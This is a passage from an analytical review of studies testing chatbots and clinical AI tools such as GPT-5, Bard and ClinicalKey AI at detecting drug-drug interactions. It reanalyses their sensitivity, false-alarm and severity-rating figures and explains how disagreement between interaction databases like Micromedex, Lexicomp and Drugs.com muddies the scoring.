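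An interaction checker looks up all 28 pairs and displays every entry it finds. A chatbot rarely writes 17 warnings, and its answer may discuss three or four combinations and leave out the rest. The user can't tell whether the model classified the other pairs as safe or never checked them.

A dose that is safe for most people can be too high for someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, so screening also has to account for the patient's condition. Van Nuland, Snoep and colleagues (2024), in *Poor performance of ChatGPT in clinical rule-guided dose interventions in hospitalized patients*, tested whether ChatGPT could use this kind of information. They collected 172 alerts about kidney function that a Dutch hospital's software had produced for 80 patients, and compared ChatGPT's advice on each with that of an expert panel. ChatGPT's advice was wrong for 53.4% of the alerts without the patient's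 details and 67.3% with them. The researchers excluded indecisive answers, so the two percentages may not cover the same alerts, but the extra information clearly didn't make the advice reliable.

Many studies of drug interactions leave out clinical details. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, for example, GPT-5 received intensive care patients' medication lists without information on doses, kidney function or other illnesses.

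### GPT-3.5 and 120 hospital patients

In *Evaluating the capability of ChatGPT in predicting drug-drug interactions*, Radha Krishnan, Hung and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the demographics, diagnoses and prescribed medicines of 120 hospital patients. They used three standard prompts and compared the answers with pharmacists' assessments of the same patients.

GPT-3.5 had many true negatives but few true positives, so its sensitivity was low. Its agreement with the pharmacists was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.077 and 0.143. Lee and colleagues were probably referring to this study when they wrote that GPT-3.5 missed about three-quarters of the interactions in hospital patients.

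Its accuracy could still have been fairly high, because every true negative counts as a correct answer.

### Why false alarms gave way to omissions

The wording of the question is one likely reason for the contrast with named pairs. Radha Krishnan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more sensitive when the prompt mentioned "drug interaction". The patients, the model and the pharmacists' assessments were the same for every prompt, so this is fairly direct evidence that wording matters, although some of the difference could be random variation between answers. *RxSafeBench* similarly found that models in simulated consultations had more trouble taking a drug risk into account when the conversation only implied it.

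A question about two named drugs contains this kind of hint, because people seldom ask about a pair unless they suspect a problem. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 agreed poorly with the pharmacists even with the best of the three prompts. A direct question doesn't guarantee a warning either. When pharmacists asked ChatGPT specifically about Paxlovid and verapamil, it reported no interaction.

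The answer format probably matters too. Al-Ashwal and colleagues made GPT-3.5 choose one of five ratings for every pair, three of which counted as an interaction. When a model answers freely about a list, every pair it doesn't mention counts as "no interaction". This produces many true negatives, but it also means that every interaction the model leaves out counts as a miss. MedCity News' *6 Questions To Ask Before Integrating AI Into A Clinical Workflow* (2025) describes a retrospective analysis that fits this pattern, in which conventional software found 280 clinically relevant interactions and AI found 80.

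The two studies also used different reference standards, a database in one and pharmacists in the other. Pharmacists may ignore interactions that a database lists but that don't matter for a particular patient. That would add to GPT-3.5's false alarms, so it can't explain why they became less common. The difference in standards could explain the low sensitivity only if the pharmacists also counted problems that GPT-3.5 left out as minor or that a database would not list.

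Many of GPT-3.5's false alarms about specific drug pairs involved clarithromycin. Even without that drug, the model would have correctly identified only about 45% of the harmless pairs, so the choice of drugs explains little of its false-alarm rate.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving a model the same patients' drugs both as a list and one pair at a time, and scoring the answers against the same reference standard.

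### Finding one interaction in a short list

Blotske and colleagues ran an experiment close to that one. They wrote 750 test cases from Lexidrug's ratings, had three pharmacists review them, and divided them equally among three tasks. In the pair task, the model had to decide whether a proposed severity rating was correct. In the three-drug task, it had to choose which of two drugs interacted with a third. In the list task, it had to name the one interacting pair among four to six drugs.

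| Model | Pair task | Three-drug task | List task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 50.1% | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 7% to 17% |

The models did worst on the pair task because it tested whether they knew the exact severity rating, which is harder than recognising an interaction. Their scores therefore can't show whether checking a list is harder than checking a pair.

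Blotske and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the number of drugs rises, because all three models scored lower on the list task than on the three-drug task. But a random guess is right half the time in the three-drug task, which has two options, and much less often in the list task, which has six or more. If we assume that a model either works out the answer or guesses at random, the three models worked out about 73%, 70% and 63% of the answers in the three-drug task, and about 67%, 77% and 63% in the list task. Most of the apparent decline may therefore come from fewer lucky guesses.

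The list task was also easier than screening a real patient. Every list contained an interaction and the prompt called for one pair, so the model never had to decide whether to give a warning or how many to give. Even so, the models missed some serious interactions. One was between the epilepsy drug phenytoin and the anticoagulant apixaban, which phenytoin makes less effective. Another was between the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and spironolactone, which together can raise potassium to a dangerous level.

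Some of the published figures contain errors. The confidence interval for Llama 3 on the three-drug task runs from 93.2% to 98.4%, which doesn't include its score of 81.5%. Judging by the case counts, the results for grades D and X on the list task also appear to be swapped. Whether or not they are, each model missed between 15% and 28% of the combinations that should be avoided according to Lexidrug.

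### Whether researchers counted the harmless cases

As with named pairs, a high detection rate means little if the test has no harmless cases. Sulaiman, Shaba and colleagues (2023) included harmless cases in *Screening the Drug-Drug Interactions Between Antimicrobials and Other Prescribed Medications*. They collected 414 prescriptions from pharmacies in Duhok, Iraq, each with at least one antimicrobial and one other medicine, and used Google's Bard and the Lexicomp database to rate the interactions.

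| Rating | Lexicomp | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| A (no known interaction) | 324 | 346 |
| B (no action needed) | 26 | 58 |
| C (monitor) | 53 | 8 |
| D (consider changing therapy) | 11 | 0 |
| X (avoid) | 0 | 2 |

Lexicomp flagged 90 prescriptions and Bard flagged 68, but they often flagged different prescriptions or rated the same ones differently, so the kappa for the ratings was only 0.01. Bard was particularly poor at finding the interactions that require action. Lexicomp rated 64 prescriptions C or D, while Bard rated only 10 C or higher. Even if all 10 were among Lexicomp's 64, Bard would have detected only 16% of them. Bard said to avoid two combinations, but Lexicomp placed neither in that category.

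*Exploring potential drug-drug interactions in discharge prescriptions* (Thapa, Karki and Shrestha, 2025) reports perfect detection by ChatGPT-4, a very different result from Bard's. The study covered 301 patients discharged from a hospital ward in Nepal in early 2024 with an average of about five medicines each. The Micromedex checker found 574 interactions in 181 of these patients.

However, the researchers gave ChatGPT only the pairs that Micromedex had already flagged and asked whether each one interacted, so it never had to screen a patient's full list. It answered "yes" all 574 times, and a program that always answered "yes" would have had the same result. Judging by the average length of the lists and how much the length varied, the patients' medicines formed roughly 3,900 pairs, so ChatGPT never assessed about 3,300 pairs that Micromedex had not flagged. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge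 that their method could not detect false positives.

The 574 also include repeats. The antibiotic cefuroxime with the stomach medicine pantoprazole accounts for 27 of them.

ChatGPT did much worse at matching Micromedex's details, and a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored higher than it on all three.

| Detail | ChatGPT-4 correct | Always giving the most common answer |
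|---|---|---|
| Severity | 37.3% | 55.6% ("major") |
| Speed of onset | 65.2% | 70.6% ("not specified") |
| Quality of the evidence | 20.6% | 73.5% ("fair") |

The evidence score matters least for patients, because it measures whether ChatGPT could guess the label one company's editors had chosen. Severity matters more, since it affects whether a doctor changes a prescription. But a high severity rating doesn't always mean a combination is a mistake. Micromedex rates the interaction between insulin glargine and metformin as major because the patient's blood sugar may fall too low, yet doctors often prescribe both to control diabetes.

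Roosan, Padua and Khan (2024), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in clinical pharmacy and the role of artificial intelligence*, also report a perfect score, here for solving simple and complex medication cases. Cases written as problems to solve are a poor test of false alarms because they usually contain a real problem.

### Five models and three oral surgeons

*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) counted both misses and false alarms, and tested newer models. The researchers simulated 500 patients who had had a wisdom tooth removed. Each took regular medicines plus a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short steroid course. Between July and October 2025, the researchers sent each case once to each of five models and asked for a single Lexicomp-style grade, where D or X meant the treatment needed attention.

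Three experienced oral surgeons rated the same cases without seeing the models' answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, which imply that the surgeons graded 50 cases D or X and the other 450 lower.

| Model | Detected, of 50 | False alarms, of 450 | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 261 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 195 | 20% |
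| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | About 198 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 44 | About 203 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 9 | 0 | 100% |

DeepSeek-Chat separated the two groups most accurately, at 91.8%, but it missed 41 of the 50 cases that needed action. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 90%. GPT-5 missed only one case, but four in five of its alarms were wrong by the surgeons' standard.

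Most of GPT-5's false alarms were small disagreements. Its grade differed from the surgeons' by two or more steps for only nine patients (1.8%), so at least 186 of its 195 false alarms must have been cases that the surgeons graded C and GPT-5 graded D. Both grades indicate a possible problem, but C means monitoring the patient and D means considering a change of treatment. A dentist who received such a warning for two patients in five might still start to ignore the warnings.

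The surgeons may also have missed some valid concerns that GPT-5 raised, because they could consult three interaction references but did not have to look up every pair. The scoring, however, could overstate the models' accuracy, because each model received credit for the right letter whether or not it had identified the right drugs. A model could warn about a harmless pair, miss a dangerous one on the same list and still be marked correct.

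The paper also misreports earlier work by Radha Krishnan and colleagues. It states that they found ChatGPT detected most clinically relevant interactions, but their abstract reports low sensitivity.

In cancer care, *Real-world evaluation of large language models in detecting drug-related problems* (2026) measures how often models agree with clinical pharmacists treating haematology patients. It covers drug-related problems in general, so the level of agreement can't be taken as a detection rate for drug interactions.

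### Katana AI

In the preprint *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues (2026) prospectively tested Katana AI, a healthcare-specific language model for checking prescriptions, on the charts of 39 surgical patients between September 2025 and February 2026. They used the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK guide to medicines, as the reference. Katana flagged 125 interactions, of which 117 were correct, for an "accuracy" of 93.6%. Pharmacists scored 85.9%, and ChatGPT scored much lower.

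This "accuracy" is Katana's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the interactions it flagged that were real, so it doesn't measure how many interactions Katana missed. A tool that correctly flagged one interaction and missed all the others would score 100%.

An earlier study by Ajeet Singh, Sivakumar and Hennessey, *Pilot testing of an AI-powered prescribing support tool for identifying drug-drug interactions*, compared the same three methods on 19 surgical patients in Cork, Ireland, who had a median of eight medicines each.

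| Method | Flagged | Confirmed in the BNF | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katana AI | 49 | 47 | 96% |
| Pharmacists | 81 | 73 | 90% |
| ChatGPT | 142 | 92 | 65% |

ChatGPT found almost twice as many confirmed interactions as Katana. The patients must have had at least 92 interactions, so Katana detected at most 51% of them, missing at least 45, and the pharmacists detected at most 79%. But the abstract concludes that Katana outperformed ChatGPT, and attributes two missed interactions to a minor software limitation. It also gives Katana's accuracy as 97.9%, although 47 out of 49 is 95.9%.

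Katana may still be useful to a busy doctor because it gave only two unconfirmed warnings, while ChatGPT gave 50. It also took less than a minute per patient in both studies, compared with about four minutes for a pharmacist. But it misses half of the interactions, so it can't replace a full check.

The pilot's authors declare no funding or conflicts of interest. Neither abstract names Katana's owner, so it is hard to judge whether anyone involved in the evaluation had a commercial interest in the result.

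### Medication reviews in English general practice

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, examined a model's answers about real patients in more detail. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, the coded health records of 277 adults in north-west England. The records included diagnoses, medicines and test results, but no free-text notes. With no way to look anything up, the model had to identify any medication safety problem, not only interactions, and suggest what to do about it.

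An experienced clinician then reviewed each record and marked the model's answer.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Model raised a concern when there was a problem | 206 of 206 |
| Model identified all the problems correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Model also proposed a fully correct response | 71 of 206 |
| Model raised no concern when there was no problem | 59 of 71 |

The model flagged patients who had a problem with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.1%. But its answer was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), and for only 34% of those who had a problem. Checking only whether the model had flagged the right patients would have missed most of its errors.

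Even the 100% is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answers while reviewing the records and may have missed the same problems the model missed. Normand and colleagues checked for this by running the model ten times per patient. When the model had first flagged no problem, it again flagged none in only 62.9% of the repeat runs. The clinician had agreed with the original answers more often than the repeat runs did, which suggests that those answers influenced the clinician's judgement.

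The researchers identified 178 failures in 148 patients and attributed only 25 to wrong facts. Some of these concerned Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. In three different cases, the model implied that the brand contained the blood thinner clopidogrel, was a calcium channel blocker or was an opioid. Such mistakes can lead to warnings about interactions with a drug the patient doesn't take.

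In the other 153 failures, the model applied knowledge badly to the patient. For someone taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, it recognised the interaction but advised withholding the methotrexate. Withholding it could have caused a serious illness to return, and the clinician would have asked a specialist first. Another patient was taking ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although the patient needed both to make up a dose of 3.75 mg.

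The model also often missed a high anticholinergic burden, the combined effect of several drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. This can cause confusion and constipation. The danger comes from the total, so a model can miss it even if it checks every pair of drugs.

The model performed worse on longer medication lists. On a score from 0 to 1 based on the clinician's marks, it averaged 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Patients with more medicines also tended to be older and have more illnesses, so the researchers could not tell whether the number of drugs itself caused the decline. Whatever the cause, the model was least reliable for the patients who most need a medication review.

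Normand and colleagues also compared several open models with an automated score, again from 0 to 1. The 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting and slightly less at low and high. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.334, MedGemma 27B scored 0.239 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.196. The automated scorer used the clinician's comments on the largest model's answers, which may have given that model an advantage. Medical training helped MedGemma beat Gemma 3, the general model it was built from, but both scored well below the 120-billion-parameter model, which is also general-purpose.

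## Severity ratings and disagreement over which interactions matter

GPT-5's answers differed from the oral surgeons' mostly on whether an interaction mattered enough to change the treatment. Interaction databases also differ on this, so the same answer from a model can be scored as right in one study and wrong in another.

### Interactions that call for no change of treatment

Drug pairs in which one drug can alter the level or effect of the other are far more common than pairs that justify changing a prescription. In 2019, Micromedex rated the interactions of metformin with two other diabetes drugs, insulin glargine and pioglitazone, as "major". Drugs.com did not list the interaction with pioglitazone, and *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* (Suriyapakorn, Chairat and colleagues, 2019) points out that metformin and pioglitazone are routinely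 used together.

Flumazenil and alprazolam are a more extreme example. Flumazenil treats overdoses of benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes alprazolam, by blocking their effect. Micromedex rates the pair as contraindicated, while the public website WebMD does not list it (Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues, 2025, *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes*). The warning has some basis, since flumazenil can cause seizures in people who depend on benzodiazepines, but a doctor who always followed it could not use flumazenil to treat an alprazolam overdose.

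Severity ratings are confusing partly because they measure different things. Micromedex's severity rating describes the possible harm, and "major" means that the interaction may be life-threatening and require medical intervention. Lexidrug's letters describe what the prescriber should do. Micromedex grades the evidence separately. In the 2019 comparison, Micromedex listed 724 interactions and graded the evidence for 378 of them as only "fair", which can mean that the documentation is poor but the drugs' pharmacology gives reason to suspect an interaction.

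An interaction that could cause serious harm does not always call for a different prescription. Combining the anticoagulant apixaban with the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, for example, raises the risk of bleeding. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com all rated this pair "major" but advised only monitoring. Researchers who compare databases often treat "major" as equivalent to Lexidrug's D rating. By that rule, a model that correctly described the danger of this pair would seem to have recommended a change of treatment.

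### How much the databases disagree

Suriyapakorn and colleagues entered 84 drugs from a Bangkok hospital into Micromedex and Drugs.com. The drugs treat metabolic syndrome (a combination of problems such as high blood pressure, high blood sugar and excess weight around the waist) and its complications. Together, the two databases flagged 1,285 interacting pairs. Micromedex listed 724 of them and Drugs.com listed 1,122. The severity ratings differed for 804 pairs (62.6%).

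That percentage combines disagreement about severity with disagreement about whether to list a pair at all.

| | Pairs | Share of the 1,285 |
|---|---|---|
| Both listed the pair with the same severity | 481 | 37.4% |
| Both listed it with different severities | 80 | 6.2% |
| Only Drugs.com listed it | 561 | 43.7% |
| Only Micromedex listed it | 163 | 12.7% |

When Micromedex and Drugs.com both listed a drug pair, they gave it the same severity rating 86% of the time. They differed on the other 80 pairs, but 22 of those are hardly disagreements, because Micromedex rated them "contraindicated" and Drugs.com rated them "major", its highest grade.

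Some of the most alarming conflicts come from differences in how the databases name drugs. The paper lists 26 pairs that one database rated "major" and the other did not list. Nine of these involve the heart drug metoprolol, which appears as two separate salts in Micromedex's results and as a single drug in Drugs.com's. Both databases gave a "major" rating to metoprolol with verapamil, the combination that killed the patient described by Saedder and colleagues, but the comparison counted it as three disagreements because the names did not match.

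The published kappa of −0.055, which would mean slightly worse agreement than chance, also understates how much the databases agree. It appears to cover only pairs that at least one database flagged. The 84 drugs form 3,486 pairs, which leaves about 2,200 for which no database listed an interaction or a warning. Counting these as agreement would raise kappa to about 0.45.

Databases overlap even less when researchers compare three. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, a 2024 Swiss comparison, found 2,496 interactions involving six anticoagulants. All three databases listed 13.2% of them, while 63.8% appeared in only one. Shareef and colleagues checked 130 real prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates and found 1,143 interacting pairs. All three of their databases listed 107 (9.4%), and 799 (69.9%) appeared in only one.

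Severity ratings can also differ far more than they did in Bangkok. For the 107 pairs that all three databases listed, Shareef and colleagues report these ratings:

| Rating | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 65 | 17 | 24 |
| Moderate | 39 | 76 | 78 |
| Minor | 3 | 14 | 5 |

All three gave the same rating to only 39 pairs. Micromedex rated the combination of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the anticoagulant dabigatran "major" and advised avoiding it, while the other two rated it "minor" and advised no action. All three recommended avoiding or replacing a drug for just two of the 107 pairs.

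The gap was even wider for selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressants. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared Micromedex with Lexi-Interact, Lexicomp's interaction checker, using prescriptions from a Beijing hospital. Among 32 pairs that both databases listed, they gave the same severity rating to five (kappa 0.034), and Micromedex rated the other 27 higher. Micromedex classed one rare pair outside that group, sertraline with the antifungal fluconazole, as contraindicated, while Lexi-Interact classed it as needing no action. Lexi-Interact gave the higher rating to another, escitalopram with the nausea drug domperidone.

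Micromedex therefore often gives higher severity ratings but lists fewer interactions. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (2025) found that Micromedex reported the fewest interactions with SSRIs and Drugs.com the most. Shareef and colleagues suggest that editors weigh evidence differently, disagree about which effects matter to patients and update their databases at different rates.

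### What an accuracy score can mean

To illustrate the problem, the table uses the counts from Bangkok to show how an expert-written database would score if it were evaluated as a model.

| Database being scored | Reference standard | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs.com | Micromedex | 77% | 50% |
| Micromedex | Drugs.com | 50% | 77% |

Micromedex does not flag half of the interactions that Drugs.com warns about. Depending on which database is the standard, these would count either as false alarms by Drugs.com or as interactions that Micromedex missed, so no model could get a perfect score against both. The choice of standard matters even more if a study counts only major interactions. On the 107 pairs from the Emirates, Lexicomp could detect at most 17 of Micromedex's 65 major interactions, a sensitivity of at most 26%.

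A single accuracy figure measures how closely a model matches one database at one threshold, which is why the chatbots that Al-Ashwal and colleagues tested scored differently against each database.

Some errors count as errors whichever database a researcher uses. For example, missing the interaction between digoxin and amiodarone would be an error under Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, which all rate it "major" and recommend a lower dose or another change in therapy. Researchers could make their results easier to interpret by reporting model performance separately for drug pairs on which the databases agree and those on which they disagree.

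The choice of drug pairs can make it unclear whether a database or a chatbot is wrong. In a 2025 comparison of databases and chatbots, Sharma and colleagues used 150 pairs of heart and diabetes drugs whose interactions standard references documented as clinically relevant. Lexicomp nevertheless classified 45 of the pairs as not interacting, while ChatGPT classified only five that way and Gemini none. Gemini therefore raised 45 false alarms if Lexicomp is correct, but none if the standard used to select the pairs is correct. Like other tests without clearly harmless pairs, this one can't show how readily Gemini raises false alarms.

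When databases disagree about an interaction's severity, researchers sometimes adopt the highest rating. The surgeons in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* did this when their references conflicted. This rule should have made high ratings from the models easier to justify, which makes GPT-5's many false alarms in that study more striking.

### GPT-5 and 101 intensive care patients

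In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (September 2026), Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 101 adults in intensive care at a hospital in Bursa, Turkey. Each patient had spent at least 48 hours there and was taking at least four medicines; the average was eight. In September 2025 the researchers gave GPT-5 each patient's medication list and told it to report only major (D) or contraindicated (X) interactions. They compared its answers with those of UpToDate's interaction checker, which uses the same letters as Lexidrug.

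The abstract gives GPT-5 a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. The researchers calculated these figures after excluding the 17 patients who had no D or X interaction according to UpToDate. For the remaining 84, they treated D as the "positive" result and X as the "negative" one. A reader of the abstract would naturally but wrongly conclude that GPT-5 found about 70% of the dangerous interactions and cleared about half of the harmless cases.

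| | UpToDate: D | UpToDate: X |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5: D** | 44 | 10 |
| **GPT-5: X** | 19 | 11 |

The sensitivity of 69.8% is the share of D cases that GPT-5 also graded D (44 of 63). It measures whether GPT-5 could tell D from X. The study counted a D interaction graded X as a miss, even though the doctor would have received a stronger warning than necessary. A program that always answered D would have had a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 75%, compared with GPT-5's accuracy of 65.5%.

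The paper's table reverses the row and column labels used above, which would make the PPV 69.8% and the sensitivity 81.5%. The paper's labels are probably wrong, because the arrangement above matches the published formulas and fits the paper's separate count of individual alerts. Under either labelling, the figures concern the choice between D and X.

GPT-5 raised 726 alerts, all graded D or X as instructed. The next table shows how UpToDate rated the same drug pairs.

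| UpToDate's rating | GPT-5's alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X (avoid) | 21 | 3% |
| D (consider changing therapy) | 59 | 8% |
| C (monitor) | 262 | 36% |
| B (no action needed) | 35 | 5% |
| No listed interaction | 349 | 48% |

Only 80 alerts (11%) concerned a pair that UpToDate rated D or X. The average patient had about seven alerts, of which fewer than one met that standard. If interactions that call for monitoring also count, the share of correct alerts rises to 47%. The right threshold depends on what a doctor would do with the alert, but GPT-5 was instructed to leave out anything less serious than D.

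Despite its many alerts, GPT-5 also missed 25 of the 84 interactions that UpToDate rated D. It flagged the other 59, or 70%. This is its actual detection rate for D interactions, and it is close to the headline sensitivity only by coincidence. Ceylan and colleagues do not report how many X interactions GPT-5 missed.

The paper also reports that GPT-5 rated as major 92.6% of the interactions that UpToDate listed as "no interaction", a figure that is easy to misread. It refers to 323 of the 349 alerts in the table's bottom row, and GPT-5 graded the other 26 as X. The prompt allowed no grade lower than major, and the table includes only pairs that GPT-5 flagged. Judging by the average length of the patients' medication lists and how much it varied, their medicines formed about 3,350 pairs, and GPT-5 raised no alert about almost four in five of them.

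Some of the 349 alerts may also have been reasonable. The reference standard excluded deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood pressure drugs, so a GPT-5 warning about one would have counted as a false alert. Databases also omit many pairs that their competitors list. In the data from the Emirates, Lexicomp did not list 179 of Micromedex's 414 pairs (43%). Those pairs included moderate and minor interactions, though, and GPT-5 presented all of its alerts as serious. Nobody with clinical expertise reviewed the disputed alerts, so the number that would have helped a patient is unknown.

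The lack of clinical details such as doses and kidney function probably also contributed, but it cannot fully explain why the two differed, because UpToDate's ratings did not depend on those details either.

The paper's figures for patients conflict. It reports a median of 0 UpToDate interactions per patient, which means that at least 51 of the 101 patients had none, but it also reports that 84 patients had at least one D or X interaction. The 84 may be interactions rather than patients. The table of alerts contains 80 pairs that UpToDate rated D or X, and GPT-5's grades divide those pairs (41, 18, 9 and 12) in almost the same proportions as the 84 cases (44, 19, 10 and 11).

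This also affects the paper's finding that GPT-5 gave a D or X alert to all 17 excluded patients. Counting all 17 as disagreements lowers the agreement from 65.5% to 54.5%. But if the 84 cases are interactions rather than patients, the number 17 has no clear meaning. The alert counts look more reliable, since 726 alerts among 101 patients gives the reported average of 7.2.

### ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug

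GPT-5 had no database to consult in Bursa, but ClinicalKey AI, a tool for clinicians from the publisher Elsevier, retrieves passages from the company's medical library and writes its answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI with Lexidrug on 280 well-known interactions. The researchers asked for each drug pair's mechanism, severity, management and level of evidence, among other details.

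| | ClinicalKey AI | Lexidrug |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 174 | 110 |
| Modify therapy | 32 | 108 |
| Monitor | 67 | 61 |
| No action | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence rated "high" | 238 (85%) | 66 (23.5%) |

ClinicalKey AI's management figures add up to 274, six pairs short, but they still clearly show that it recommended avoiding many combinations that Lexidrug's editors considered manageable. It also rated many "moderate" interactions as "major" and hardly ever used "minor".

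The two systems agreed much more often on how the drugs interact. The paper reports over 99% agreement on whether the mechanism is pharmacokinetic or pharmacodynamic. Agreement could still be very high, but the paper's table allows at most 97%, because Lexidrug classified 195 pairs as pharmacokinetic and ClinicalKey AI classified 203, with smaller differences in other categories. A tool can therefore identify why two drugs interact and still give different advice from an expert-written database about what to do.

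One example is the interaction between acid suppressants and some cancer drugs. Erlotinib, dasatinib and pazopanib are tyrosine kinase inhibitors, pills that block signals cancer cells use to grow. The body absorbs them well only when the stomach is acidic. Proton pump inhibitors, such as omeprazole, strongly reduce stomach acid for a long time and can cut the amount of these drugs that reaches the blood by 40% to 60%.

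ClinicalKey AI often responded to such pairs with advice to avoid the combination and stop the acid suppressant completely. This is pharmacologically sound, since losing half of a cancer drug could make the treatment fail. But a patient with severe reflux may then be left with untreated symptoms, or a doctor may choose a less effective cancer drug to avoid the interaction. It would be better to ask why the patient needs the acid suppressant and whether a shorter-acting medicine, taken at a different time of day, would be enough. Avoiding the combination may still be the right advice, but that depends on more than the mechanism of the interaction.

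The difference in evidence grades is even larger. ClinicalKey AI rated the evidence "high" for at least 172 pairs that Lexidrug graded lower. The researchers suspect that its grades reflect the reputation of the source rather than the strength of the evidence in it. A case report describes one patient, so even in a respected journal it is weak evidence that the drugs caused the problem. A doctor who sees "avoid" next to "high evidence" might not realise that the warning is based on a few such reports.

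The wording of the prompt could also explain much of the gap in evidence grades. The researchers asked ClinicalKey AI for an "evidence level" without defining one, then compared its answers with a six-level scale that they had reduced to three levels, so the model may have applied a looser meaning of "high". The prompt also offered only "Monitor/Adjust/Avoid" as management choices, leaving out "no action". That omission cannot explain the extra "avoid" advice, because only one of Lexidrug's 280 entries fell into the "no action" category.

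ClinicalKey AI named alternative drugs for 278 of the 280 pairs, compared with 150 for Lexidrug, and stated how soon the interaction would begin for 276, compared with 193. The researchers checked only whether this information was present. Lexidrug may leave a field empty because no reliable data exist, and a model's estimate in its place may not be useful to the doctor. Sharma and colleagues used a similar measure of completeness, and all three chatbots scored 100%.

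### Two models and the antidotes

The ClinicalKey AI paper cites Yaowaluk and colleagues as evidence that other models also exaggerate severity, but that study compared two databases, Micromedex and WebMD, on interactions involving 38 antidotes and 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Micromedex listed 100 interacting pairs and WebMD listed 118, but only 64 of the 154 distinct pairs appeared in both. The kappa for severity was −0.126, although this figure seems to exclude the many pairs that neither database listed, as in the comparison from Bangkok.

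In May 2025, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both databases' ratings for 19 serious interactions and asked for a single "consensus" rating for each. The databases disagreed on 12 of them, and both models chose the more severe rating in all 12 cases.

However, the prompt had instructed the models to prefer the more severe rating in cases of disagreement unless there was a strong mechanistic argument for the lower one. The result therefore shows that the models followed an instruction, but not which rating they would have chosen without it. The models departed from the databases only once. Both databases gave the antidote methylene blue with cyproheptadine their highest rating, and o3 rated the combination one level lower.

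Nine of the 12 disagreements involved methylene blue, which Micromedex rated as contraindicated with several antidepressants and other drugs, while WebMD rated the same pairs "serious". Methylene blue blocks an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, so combining it with an antidepressant that raises serotonin can cause serotonin syndrome, which is sometimes fatal. One judgement about methylene blue could therefore account for most of the apparent tendency towards higher ratings. The researchers did not check the models' ratings against expert opinion, and they describe this tendency as a hypothesis for later studies.

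### Whether a higher rating is safer

Yaowaluk and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians prioritize the more severe rating when databases conflict, to protect patients and reduce legal liability. They cite earlier work showing that many practitioners already do this. The argument is strongest when a missed interaction could kill the patient and another treatment works equally well. An unnecessary warning does little harm if, for example, the doctor can easily prescribe a different antibiotic.

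A high rating from a model may also be correct. The ClinicalKey AI paper acknowledges that some of the tool's apparently excessive ratings could reflect newer research than Lexidrug's. The choice of reference may make models look more cautious than they are. Both the ClinicalKey AI study and the one in Bursa used references with Lexidrug's grading system, and Lexidrug's ratings tend to be milder than Micromedex's. A model that reproduced Micromedex's ratings of the 107 pairs from the Emirates would appear to inflate severity if judged against Lexicomp, because it would rate 65 of them major, while Lexicomp rated only 17 major.

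Avoiding a drug can also harm the patient. A severity rating describes what may happen if the patient takes both drugs, but not what may happen if one is withheld. The ClinicalKey AI paper cites Wu and colleagues, who use the term "safety paradox" for overly restrictive advice that deprives patients of treatment they need. A study that counts only overlooked interactions does not measure this harm.

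The risk of avoiding an interacting drug is especially clear when the drug is an antidote. Ethanol treats methanol poisoning, but WebMD rates its interaction with metformin as serious because the combination may cause a build-up of lactic acid. A doctor treating a poisoned patient who takes metformin could stop the metformin, monitor the patient's blood acidity or use another antidote, fomepizole. If fomepizole is unavailable, withholding ethanol could be far more dangerous than the interaction. A model that chose the stricter rating without considering the poisoning would make the patient less safe.

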